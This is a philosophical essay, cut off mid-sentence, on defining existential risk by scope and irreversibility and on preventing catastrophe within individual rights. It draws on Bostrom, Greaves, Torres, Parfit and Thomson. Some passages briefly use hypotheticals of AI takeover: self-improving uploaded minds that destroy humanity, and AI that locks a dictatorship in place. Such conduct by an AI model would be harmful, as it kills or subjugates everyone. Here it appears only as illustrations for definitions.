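# Existential risk defined by scope and irreversibility, and coordination against it within individual rights

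## Risk, recovery and rights: the basic ideas

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a comparably bad and lasting loss for humanity as a whole. An existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Philosophers and risk researchers use both terms widely but define them in different ways, partly because they disagree about what would make the catastrophe so bad.

When a driver dies in a car crash, the loss is final for the driver, but other people go on living. The family grieves, an insurer pays, a court may hold someone responsible, and the highway authority may rebuild the junction. After the end of humanity, nobody remains to do any of this. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), the starting point for most later discussion, puts the fatal car crash and the existential risk in different corners of a grid for classifying risks. It matters in practice whether the end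 of humanity is a different kind of risk or only the car crash multiplied by several billion. If nobody can repair the damage afterwards, all the protection has to come beforehand, which raises the question of what governments and other people may do to individuals to prevent the damage.

### Risk and probability

A risk is the chance of a bad event, not the event itself. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) treats an existential catastrophe as a type of possible event and an existential risk as the risk of such an event. People blur this distinction in everyday speech when they call an asteroid "a risk". The distinction matters because a measure can change how likely an event is without changing how bad it would be, or the reverse. Arms control may only make a nuclear war less likely, while stores of food may only reduce the harm it would do.

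Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction from past frequencies, as a casino can with roulette numbers, because humanity has never gone extinct. Bostrom therefore took probability to mean the best current subjective estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. His later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines it more precisely as roughly the credence, or degree of belief, that an ideally reasonable observer should have on the evidence now available. Public fear or complacency therefore does not change the size of a risk. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller who cannot tell whether a cave houses a hungry lion. The cave is unsafe for her even if it is in fact empty.

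The first atomic test is the same case on the largest scale. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might "ignite" the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because the knowledge of the time left some probability of disaster. On this view, a good outcome does not show that people were entitled to take the risk. The view also has the odd consequence that a physicist can make a risk disappear by finishing a calculation, without changing anything else in the world, because risk is relative to a body of evidence. That seems tolerable, since people have to decide on the evidence they have.

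Calculations can also be wrong. Suppose an analysis gives a very small probability to some catastrophe X. Allowing for the possibility that the analysis contains a serious flaw, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The risk from a flawed analysis is then one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate. Bostrom, drawing on work by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, concludes that when experts judge a risk to be very small, most of it may lie in the possibility that they have made a mistake. The point is sound but weaker than it seems, because the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw are usually both guesses,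 and anyone who wants an alarming total can get one by guessing high.

### How societies handle ordinary risks

People have learned to live with most dangers by trial and error. Bostrom's examples are poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics, and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. After something goes wrong, people find out why and change the design or the rule.

Insurance deals with the losses that remain. If a thousand households each have a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of losing a house worth 300,000 dollars, each household's expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is 300 dollars a year. If every household pays about that much into a shared pool, the pool can rebuild the one house that burns in an average year. If there is instead a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a single fire destroys all thousand houses, the expected loss per household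 is still 300 dollars, but in the year of the fire the pool owes 300 million dollars and has only its savings. Real insurers pass part of such a loss on to companies elsewhere, which is impossible when the loss strikes the whole world.

Courts also hold people liable for the harms they wrongfully cause. Compensation repairs some of the damage, and the prospect of paying it makes people more careful. Neither works for extinction, because no claimant or court would remain. Anyone who risks causing it can be sure they would never have to pay. Bostrom writes in a footnote, "Only a fool would bet on human extinction", since nobody could collect. He was discussing whether betting odds could measure the probability of extinction, but the point applies equally to insurance against it.

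All these arrangements assume that some people survive. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom therefore calls the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, "unworkable" for existential risks. He notes that people can sometimes learn from a milder version of an event they could not survive. For example, small meteor impacts help astronomers estimate the frequency of large ones. But most of the serious risks, he adds, have no precedent.

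The ordinary methods of learning from mistakes work only if there are survivors who can still recover. The cases that Greaves wants a definition to cover include two in which survivors cannot. In one, a war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In the other, an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the whole world. In both cases people could, in principle, learn from the mistake, but after the war or pandemic they lack the means to correct it, and under the regime they lack the freedom.

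### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Researchers often discuss existential risk together with global catastrophic risk, the chance of a disaster that does very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity can recover. In reporting current usage, *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, which covers both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, finds Bostrom's definitions the most popular but calls them techno-utopian.

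ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition. Bostrom and Ćirković proposed a threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation sets its threshold at a tenth of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people today. The influenza pandemic of 1918 falls between the two death thresholds. It killed an estimated 17.4 million to 100 million people, or between 1 and 5 per cent of those then alive.

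The 1918 influenza pandemic was not an existential catastrophe on any reading of the term. When Bostrom plotted world population over the last century, the pandemic and the two world wars appeared as, at most, a slight slowing of growth. Population is a limited measure of recovery and doesn't capture what the dead or the bereaved lost, but it does show that humanity as a whole carried on.

A high death toll does not by itself make a catastrophe existential. One team of modellers that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine as smoke blocks the sun. Another team expects much less smoke and a milder result. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, so even if the higher estimate is right, whether the war would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether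 the survivors and their descendants could recover.

Under the scope-and-irreversibility definition, a catastrophe is existential when it affects everyone and nobody can recover from it. The closest earlier concept is Bostrom's 2002 category of "global, terminal" risks, although his formal definition in the same essay is based on lost potential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, interprets Bostrom as requiring both features and objects that this sets the bar needlessly high, because it puts mass suffering on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection. He wrote that calling a disaster endurable does not mean it is acceptable, and his examples of endurable disasters include a world war and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years.

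### Rights and side constraints

Prevention has to begin before anyone is harmed, so it will often restrict people who have hurt nobody. Bostrom wrote that prevention requires a willingness to bear "moral and economic" costs. The moral costs include any harm prevention does to people's rights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry defines a right as an entitlement to act or to be in a certain state, or an entitlement that others act or refrain from acting. The kind of right that matters most here is the claim. A person A has a claim that B do something if and only if B owes A a duty to do it. A claim differs from a liberty, which is only the absence of a duty not to do something. If no rule forbids a dangerous experiment, a laboratory may be at liberty to run it without having any claim that others let it go ahead.

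A claim can be negative, such as a claim not to be assaulted, or positive, such as a claim to welfare assistance. The right to life can be both. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) takes it to include a right not to be killed and a right to be rescued from impending death. In his account, people hold this right against everyone else and can also demand that the state enforce it. Rights can therefore give reasons to prevent a catastrophe as well as limit how anyone may do so.

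The idea of rights as limits owes much to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick called rights side constraints, meaning that they restrict what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, even a good one. Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) shows how this differs from treating respect for rights as one more goal. In one case, a villain threatens to kill five people unless you kill Charles. If the goal were to minimize killings, you should kill Charles. Thomson, like Nozick, holds that you may not. Charles's right limits what you may do to him, and the fact that the villain will commit more wrongs of the same kind is not enough to override it.

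### Infringing a right and violating it

Thomson also drew the distinction on which the phrase "without violating rights" depends. If someone has a right that a certain thing not happen, other people infringe the right by bringing that thing about, and they violate it if they also act wrongly in doing so. An infringement with sufficient justification is therefore not a violation. *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* defines the terms in much the same way and adds that an act is not an infringement at all if it is suitably authorised, for instance by the right-holder's permission.

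In Feinberg's example, a hiker in high mountains meets a sudden blizzard that threatens her life. She finds a cabin that its owner has locked and boarded up for the winter, smashes a window and climbs in. For three days she eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone would agree that she may do this, and that she owes the owner for the window, the food and the furniture. Feinberg infers that the owner's right was still in force during the storm, because she could hardly have a duty to compensate him if she had infringed no right. Since she was allowed to act as she did, she infringed the right without violating it.

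Alternatively, the owner's right, stated in full, may never have covered blizzards, in which case the hiker infringed nothing. Feinberg replies that this misdescribes how most people understand property and turns her payment into something like charity. The reply is strong but not decisive. One could hold that she owes the money because it is unfair to push the cost of one's survival onto a stranger, whether or not the stranger had a right against it. The two accounts differ little in practice, since on both she may go in and should pay.

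Preventing a catastrophe without violating rights is therefore a weaker requirement than preventing it without infringing them at all. Under the stricter requirement, a person would have to stay out of the cabin, but under the weaker one they may enter if the justification is good enough, and they then owe the owner compensation. They can pay it because the owner is still there. Likewise, when prevention succeeds, the people whose rights it infringed are alive and can be compensated, unlike the victims of an extinction.

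The weaker demand still rules out many actions. In another of Thomson's cases, a child will die without a drug, and the only supply is in a locked box that belongs to someone who is out of town. Thomson thinks bystanders may break the box open but must offer to pay at least some of the cost. If they could save the child only by killing the owner, they would have to let the child die. The right not to be killed is more stringent than a right over a box, meaning that it takes more to override it. Consent also matters, since breaking the box open seems more suspect to her if the owner has answered the telephone and refused.

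Thomson applied the same vocabulary to Nozick's rule that nobody may violate side constraints. The rule would be trivial if "violate" meant "wrongly infringe", since nobody may act wrongly. She takes him to mean, at least in that passage, that nobody may ever infringe a right, and on that reading the hiker must stay outside in the snow. She points out that elsewhere Nozick left open whether the constraints are absolute or whether people may breach them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

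## Scope: who must be affected

The scope-and-irreversibility definition requires a catastrophe to affect everyone. "Everyone" could mean the roughly 8 billion people now alive, all the generations who might follow them, or a wider class of beings that includes other animals or intelligent machines. The choice affects whether old age counts as an existential catastrophe, and how much worse a war would be if it also killed the last survivors. Bostrom changed how he measured scope between his 2002 and 2013 papers.

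### Bostrom's two grids

In 2002, Bostrom classified risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly each member of the group would fare. He used three levels of scope: personal, local and global. A global risk threatens all of humankind, in which he included "our successors". He divided intensity into endurable and terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of the sort of life they aspire to.

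A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal, as is a lifetime in prison. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. The same event can fall into different categories for different groups. Bostrom thought that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk but might be terminal for the cities most likely to be targets.

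By 2013, Bostrom had added two levels of scope above the global one. A trans-generational harm affects humanity for many generations, and a pan-generational harm affects all, or almost all, future generations. He renamed intensity "severity" and called its worst level "crushing", meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. He also added a level for imperceptible harms, such as the loss of one hair. An existential risk now had to be at least crushing and at least pan-generational. Without the imperceptible harms, his examples in the two grids are:

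| Scope | 2002, endurable | 2002, terminal | 2013, endurable | 2013, crushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Stolen car | Fatal car crash | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational | (no such level) | (no such level) | Dark age | Ageing |
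| Pan-generational | (no such level) | (no such level) | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |

In 2002 Bostrom classed a ten-year Nazi-style empire as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. In 2013 he classed a short-lived global tyranny as crushing, and it fell short of an existential risk only because it ended too soon. The classification changed because he first treated humanity's inability to recover as part of intensity, but later treated how long the harm lasts as part of scope, which left severity to describe mainly what happens to each victim. The two versions usually agree, but they can differ when a harm lasts for all future generations even though people could have ended it.

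### Space and time on one axis

Between the two papers, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published another grid in their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Its widest scope, "transgenerational", covered the current world population and all generations that could come to exist. Torres objected in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015) that this axis mixes how far a harm spreads in space (personal, local and global) with how far it spreads in time (transgenerational).

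Torres's clearest example is a mutation in one person's egg or sperm cells that its carriers can survive. At any moment it may affect only one person, but it can pass to descendants indefinitely. The grid has no cell for such a harm, which is personal and endurable but transgenerational. The bombing of Hiroshima struck one city but affected several generations, while Superstorm Sandy in New York was also local but, Torres judged, affected only one generation. Torres therefore replaced the single measure with two, the number of people an event affects at a given moment and the number it affects over time. An existential risk would be global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity.

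The criticism is sound, and it also applies to the 2013 grid, where both new levels refer to humanity as a whole and the inherited mutation still does not fit. But it does not change which events count as existential, because neither scheme counts a harm confined to one family or one city.

Separating scope in space from scope in time matters especially for genocide. A destroyed people does not return, while a dark age passes, yet a single axis places genocide below a dark age, as if it were smaller in time as well as in space. Torres's two questions would show genocide as local in space and permanent in time. This answers part of the complaint in *Endgame Philosophy*, which accuses Bostrom of playing down genocide and Indigenous suffering. It cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecosystem collapse, forced relocation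 and cultural disintegration that others dread from climate change.

When a genocide destroys a people, the loss is as final for them as extinction would be for humanity. But outsiders survive a genocide, and they can shelter refugees, punish the killers and keep a record of the dead. This is a reason to keep a separate category for harms that leave no outsiders, though the victims of genocide matter no less, and the survival of outsiders helps them little if those outsiders do nothing.

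Two weeks later, Torres's *A New Typology of Risks* (2015) also objected that if "transgenerational" already means global and permanent, the definition of a terminal harm does not need the word "permanently". This is right about extinction but not about harms that people survive, because a loss can be permanent for a person without being permanent for humanity, and the reverse. A brief tyranny can ruin its victims for the rest of their lives, while the destruction of a cultural heritage deprives every later generation of something without ruining anyone's life. A definition that covers both extinction and permanent oppression has to specify how badly each person fares as well as how many generations suffer.

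### Three readings of "everyone"

Ageing is the hardest case for anyone who reads "everyone" as the people now alive. Without a medical breakthrough, almost all of them will be dead within about a century. Death is irreversible, so on this reading ageing would be a nearly certain existential catastrophe. Bostrom noticed a similar result in 2002. If a desirable future has to include the people alive today, then even a smooth passage to a far better world would be a major existential risk if it took eighty years, since most of them would die first. He said that whether a desirable future has to include them was a deep problem about value, and he left it unresolved.

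Counting everyone who will ever live does not separate ageing from existential risks, because ageing kills future people too. The 2013 grid classifies ageing as trans-generational, affecting many generations but not almost all of them, which makes sense only if somebody eventually finds a cure. Without a cure, ageing would meet Bostrom's stated conditions for pan-generational scope and crushing severity.

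In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres classifies ageing as global and terminal but only generational, because individuals die of old age while the population does not. This is right, but it doesn't follow from Torres's own question about how many people an event affects over time, since ageing affects everyone in every generation. The population survives ageing because people die at different times and others are born to replace them. So an existential catastrophe must leave nobody able to carry on, not merely harm each person sooner or later.

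If scope includes later generations, a catastrophe can be large even if it kills nobody. In *The fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell imagined two global catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills most people, but a few million survive and their descendants may restore the population. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so nobody dies early, but the species ends with the last generation. The war is by far the larger catastrophe if scope means the number of living people killed, but the sterilisation is larger if scope includes later generations, provided that the survivors of the war recover.

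However, the phrase "all people who will ever live" is not quite right here, because it excludes the later generations that the sterilisation would prevent. The relevant group must include the people who would otherwise have lived. Bostrom avoids the difficulty in a note to his 2013 paper, where he writes that a catastrophe may "affect or pre-empt" future generations. People also disagree about whether someone who never exists can lose anything or have a right to anything.

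A wider definition would require that all agents, or all sentient beings (those that can have experiences), be affected. Taken literally, this would exclude some of the clearest cases of existential risk. A virus that killed every human and spared all other animals would leave most of the sentient creatures on Earth alive. Greaves notes that some people even think humanity's early extinction would be good on balance, because of what humans do to other species. Bostrom allows for a still wider "cosmic" scope, for disasters that would also destroy the chance of intelligent or self-aware beings arising anywhere in the part of the universe that events on Earth can influence, but he does not require this scope for an existential risk. Philosophers who look beyond the human species usually ask only which other beings could carry on in humanity's place.

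### Parfit's comparison

Derek Parfit showed that how bad extinction is depends greatly on whether future generations are counted. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. He wrote that most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was very much greater. Bostrom quotes the passage to support his claim that existential catastrophes are especially bad because they would destroy the future.

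If we count only people now alive, most people are right that the first war accounts for most of the loss. It kills 7.92 billion of the world's 8 billion people, and killing the rest adds 80 million deaths, about one ninety-ninth as many. Sagan (1983) made a similar point in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that, measured by the death toll, killing everyone on Earth is only about ten times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions.

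The result reverses when later generations count. Parfit observed that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, while the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If a billion people can live on it at any one time, and each lives for about a century, the number of future lives is

(10⁹ people × 10⁹ years) ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

The last 80 million deaths would then also prevent 10 million billion future lives, more than a million times the number of people who died in the first 99 per cent. Sagan assumed a constant population and a much shorter future of ten million years, roughly the lifetime of a successful species. He still estimated that some 500 trillion people were yet to come, which made the stakes of extinction about a million times greater than those of a war that killed hundreds of millions.

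Both calculations depend on what happens to the survivors. Suppose the present population is N, peace would secure F future lives, and the surviving 1 per cent have a probability r of rebuilding and having the same future. If they fail, F is lost. The expected losses are:

- from peace to 99 per cent killed: 0.99N + (1 − r)F
- from 99 to 100 per cent killed: 0.01N + rF

When F is vastly larger than N, the last step is the greater one only if r is more than about one half. Parfit's conclusion therefore holds only if the survivors are more likely than not to recover. That seems a reasonable assumption for 80 million survivors, though hardly certain. A few thousand would presumably have a lower chance, and most of the loss might have happened before the last person died. Torres adds that a permanent worldwide tyranny could close off the future as effectively as killing everyone, so the difference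 between peace and the worst disasters that people survive may be just as great.

The case of a few thousand survivors also shows that "everyone" cannot mean that every person dies. If 8,000 people survive out of 8 billion, the disaster has killed all but one in a million, and it has surely affected the survivors too. It would be strange if one family surviving in a bunker could stop the disaster from being existential. Bostrom's 2013 wording allows exceptions, since a harm can be global if it affects "a large part" of the population and pan-generational if it affects almost all future generations.

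A deeper objection is that people who are never born are not missing anything. Torres, in a later article on extinction caused by artificial superintelligence, separates equivalence views from further-loss views. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. On a further-loss view, the absence of people afterwards is an additional loss. Someone who holds an equivalence view can accept Parfit's and Sagan's arithmetic and still think the last step is small, because they don't think the future lives should be counted.

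One can reject an equivalence view without treating the unborn as victims. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom also quotes, describes the future of humanity as a vast project, or network of overlapping projects, that people broadly share. It includes the search for knowledge, the growth of artistic traditions and the hope that one's grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own. On this view, the deaths of the last survivors matter so much because they would end all of these. The view does not yield a ratio of a million to one, so it may persuade people who distrust such numbers.

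### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Greaves also does not limit the term to the species *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species tracks what people have reason to value. If distant descendants changed so much that they could not have interbred with people today, the change need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable.

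Greaves argues that losing humanity would be worse than losing most other species because humans have an especially high capacity for well-being and are intelligent enough to raise their standard of living and perhaps settle other planets. Successors with the same qualities would preserve what mattered. She therefore adds sentience to Bostrom's formula and concludes that the best definition based on extinction alone is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life." The definition includes "premature" because physical processes will eventually end humanity anyway.

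Adding sentience to the definition matters if unconscious machines replace people. Intelligent life would continue in Bostrom's sense, but he would still call the outcome an existential catastrophe because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. Under Greaves's formula the outcome is extinction, though she notes that it need not be a catastrophe if the machines later created many other beings whose lives went well.

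Greaves writes "Earth-originating" rather than "on Earth" because she thinks physical location has no moral importance in itself. If the Earth became uninhabitable but people had established comparably good settlements elsewhere, their absence from Earth would not be an existential catastrophe. But an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of everyone on Earth.

A settlement on another planet shows how the readings of "everyone" differ. Suppose a disaster kills 8 billion people on Earth and spares 10,000 settlers who can support themselves. It has affected practically everyone now alive, but over generations it may prove to be an interruption. The scope-and-irreversibility definition should probably use the longer measure here, because extinction would leave no survivors to carry on. The disaster would still be the worst in history. If the settlement depended on supplies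 from Earth, this reasoning would not apply, because the settlers would soon die too.

Many critics distrust this broad meaning of "humanity". Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the first wave of research on existential risk to an explicitly transhumanist outlook, with its hope of using technology to move beyond the present human condition. The origin of an idea does not refute it, and the point about gradual evolution does not depend on that hope. But Bostrom also claims that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe. That claim will persuade only people who already think such a transformation is important, and the ideas of scope and irreversibility do not require it.

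In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres asks what counts as intelligent life. Would it survive a volcanic winter that killed all humans but spared the chimpanzees? Bostrom requires language, science and cumulative culture, so by his standard it fairly clearly would not, unless the chimpanzees' descendants later developed these things. The essay also contains two more difficult cases.

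In Torres's problem of good extinction, *Homo sapiens* evolves over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. Anyone who defines existential risk as human extinction has to count this as a catastrophe. In the problem of bad extinction, engineers copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copies multiply, make themselves far more intelligent, destroy humanity and then flourish across the cosmos. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and, by some standards, fulfilled its potential. Yet almost anyone would call the killing of all humans a catastrophe, and Torres points out that Bostrom does too.

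Torres tentatively proposes to define the group at risk as the current population or "any future population that we care about". This gives the expected answer in both cases, but it makes the definition depend on who "we" are. People who would welcome being replaced by machines and people who would dread it would disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had occurred, even if they agreed about what had happened.

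The scope-and-irreversibility definition suggests a simpler way to separate the two cases: by who is harmed, regardless of whether observers value the successors. In the gradual succession, each generation lives out its life and raises children, and no one loses anything. In the violent one, the machines kill every living person, and their later success does not bring anyone back.

This solution works only where the end of humanity harms the people alive at the time. If everyone freely decided to have no more children, humanity could die out within about a century without anyone being harmed. In 2002 Bostrom discussed this possibility together with collective suicide and thought both unlikely, but he held that collective suicide would still be an existential disaster if the decision were a mistake. Anyone who would say the same about a peaceful decision to stop having children has to count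 the generations who would have followed among those affected.

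## Irreversibility: what it means that recovery is impossible

The scope-and-irreversibility definition also requires that nobody can recover from the catastrophe. The terms "long-lasting", "permanent" and "irreversible" differ in meaning, though people often use them interchangeably for such a loss. A loss is long-lasting if it continues for a long time, permanent if it in fact lasts for the rest of humanity's future, and irreversible if people cannot undo it or are very unlikely ever to do so.

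### Irreversible, permanent and long-lasting

Suppose civilisation collapses and the survivors have an even chance of rebuilding it. If they fail, and their descendants live by subsistence farming until the species dies out, the loss is permanent, but it was not irreversible when it happened, because they might well have succeeded. If they rebuild after two thousand years, the loss was long-lasting but neither irreversible nor permanent. A loss can also be irreversible without being permanent, if people have almost no hope of undoing it but succeed through luck.

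In 2002, Bostrom described the surviving victims of a terminal harm as "irreversibly crippled", but his definition of existential risk refers to outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. In most of his examples, either word gives the same classification. He counted stifling "dark ages" as endurable, even if they covered the whole world, provided they ended.

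The harshest of Bostrom's endurable cases is a ten-year Nazi-style empire, which he noted could still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups. Recovery therefore means the recovery of humanity as a whole. It can't mean restoring everything that was lost, because then every war would be irreversible. The people the regime murdered do not come back, but after it falls, others can again live freely and govern themselves.

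The empire can be called "ten-year" only in hindsight, since its subjects cannot know in its first year whether it will last ten years or ten thousand. Greaves points out that if an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the value of humanity's future, someone speaking shortly after a totalitarian takeover cannot be certain that one has happened. The same is true of any definition that requires permanence, because the regime could still fall later. Irreversibility is easier to judge at the time because it depends on how likely the regime is to fall, and people can gather evidence about that from its weapons, police and remaining rivals.

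The drawback is that a judgment that something is irreversible may look wrong later. If people overthrow a regime that had almost no chance of falling, it seems odd to say that they recovered from something irreversible. Greaves suggests describing this as two events, an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Cotton-Barratt's term for an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. The description is clumsy, but it explains why people had such strong reason to prevent the takeover even though it turned out much less badly than they had feared.

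### How unlikely recovery has to be

If recovery had to be literally impossible, perhaps no event would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves observes that a quantum fluctuation, an extraordinarily improbable random rearrangement of matter, could restore humanity after extinction "down to the last atom". One might reply that only "live", or realistic, possibilities count. She answers that whether a possibility is live depends on how probable it is, so anyone who replies this way has already given up the demand for strict impossibility.

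Greaves also gives a less fanciful case, *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and advanced technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out. People still have around a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. She thinks this chance, though worth having, is too small to stop the takeover from being an existential catastrophe. This seems right, because people who would do almost anything to prevent a regime with no chance of falling would try about as hard to prevent one with a 1 per cent chance.

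The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that environmental damage may likewise fall on a continuum of reversibility. People can often restore developed land, and even forests, but sometimes restoration is prohibitively expensive or impossible. The harder it is for the survivors of a catastrophe to rebuild, the less likely they are to succeed, so a scale of difficulty is also roughly a scale of probability. Partial recovery complicates this. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if people can do something to restore the earlier state but not enough. By that standard, a few farming villages on the site of a ruined city do not amount to recovery.

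The criterion therefore has to count a catastrophe as irreversible when the chance of recovery is below some threshold. That threshold is well defined only if we also specify how long people have to recover, whether to assume that they will act well, and whose estimate of the chance to use.

The length of time matters because small chances add up. If a world dictatorship has a one in a thousand chance of falling each year, the chance that it falls within *t* years is

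1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵗ.

A regime with a constant 0.1 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 63 per cent chance of falling within a thousand years and more than a 99.9 per cent chance within ten thousand. It would probably outlive everyone who saw it begin, but it would almost certainly fall if humanity lasted long enough. For the chance of its falling within a million years to be 1 per cent, the annual chance would have to be about one in 100 million. So it takes much stronger evidence to show that a regime will probably never fall than to show that it will outlast its first subjects.

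A thousand-year tyranny seems better described as long-lasting than as existential, though it would be among the worst things that could happen. Some readers will think it should count as existential. Sunstein speaks of restoration "on a relevant timescale", and one could set a limit of, say, five hundred years. But that limit would abandon the idea that recovery is impossible, and someone would have to explain why it should be five hundred years and not four hundred.

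The chance of recovery should also reflect how people are likely to behave, not the best they could do. Almost any dictatorship would collapse if all its subjects refused to obey at once, so few would count as irreversible if the threshold assumed that everyone did the best possible thing. Greaves makes a similar objection to measuring humanity's potential this way, arguing that permanent dictatorships worry people precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best course. Sunstein describes a milder case from American environmental law. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, reasoned in 1989 that officials become reluctant to tear down a project once it is built, so a decision they could still reverse in principle may be hard to reverse in practice.

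Another of Greaves's cases, *Secret lock-in*, also raises the problem of whose estimate to use. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement reasonably hopes to overthrow it within a lifetime. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that powerful AI has made the regime permanent. The chance of recovery may be quite good on the resistance's evidence, but it is close to zero on the inner circle's. If the resistance later learns the truth, its estimate will fall close to zero too. But it would be strange to say that the catastrophe happened on that day, because the regime had been secure from the start.

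One solution is to use the objective chance of recovery, which depends on the facts of the situation whether or not anyone knows them. People already say that a fair coin has a one in two chance of landing heads, even if the laws of physics determine how it will fall. The dictators' technology makes the objective chance of overthrow tiny from the first day. Greaves considers this approach but is inclined to prefer probabilities based on evidence, because objective chances depend on whether one describes the world in terms of politics, psychology or chemistry, and it is unclear which description should count. Her worry is serious in general, but ordinary facts about armies, surveillance and public support seem to be the right level of description for judging whether a regime can fall. This section will use objective chances in that rough sense. The size of an existential *risk* still depends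 on the evidence available.

### Who sets the threshold

Greaves doesn't say how small the chance of recovery must be, but her discussion of a related figure suggests a range. On one of her definitions, which the next section sets out, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large enough fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. This expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. She says the fraction might be 90 per cent, though 50 would also be reasonable. Suppose, for simplicity, that a full recovery would restore all the value and a failure to recover would lose it all. Then an event that leaves less than a 10 per cent chance of recovery destroys more than 90 per cent of the expected value, and one that leaves less than a 50 per cent chance destroys more than 50 per cent.

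A threshold of 50 per cent is too high for a definition based on irreversibility, since a patient with a 45 per cent chance of getting better would not say that recovery was impossible. A threshold of 5 or 10 per cent is closer to what people mean by "impossible", and the chance of recovering from the dictatorship with the narrow escape hatch is well below either.

Historians and ecologists can help estimate how likely the survivors of a nuclear war would be to rebuild, but research cannot settle exactly how low the chance of recovery must be before it no longer counts, because that is a value judgement. Greaves thinks some vagueness here is desirable because the concept is vague too. To classify risks, each author need only state a figure and keep to it, as researchers do with the death tolls that mark a global catastrophe.

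The chance of recovery below which a disaster counts as irreversible matters more if governments claim special powers against existential risks. Setting this threshold high counts more events as existential risks and gives officials more occasions to use those powers, while setting it very low could exclude disasters from which people have almost no hope of recovering. Because those officials have an interest in where the threshold is set, they should not set it alone or change it during a crisis. A legislature could set it publicly in advance, when nobody yet knows which measures it will be used to justify.

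Wherever the threshold is set, it may separate two almost identical disasters. A 4.9 per cent chance of recovery is not meaningfully worse than a 5.1 per cent chance. The threshold is tolerable for deciding what to call an event, but it would be a poor guide to how much effort to put into preventing it.

### Why irreversibility gives waiting a value

Economists have shown that irreversibility matters to a decision even when nobody is in danger. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices between developing and preserving a natural area, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. In Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein recounts it, the authorities must decide whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it, without knowing how much people will value the forest in future. They can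 still allow logging later if they keep the forest now, but they cannot get it back once it is cleared.

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, presents the result as a decision over two periods. Developing the land yields D₁ in the first period and D₂ in the second. Preserving it through both periods yields either a high benefit H, with probability q, or a low benefit L. The high benefit is worth more than developing the land in the second period and the low one is worth less, so H > D₂ > L. If the decision maker will learn nothing between the two periods, preserving the land is the better choice when

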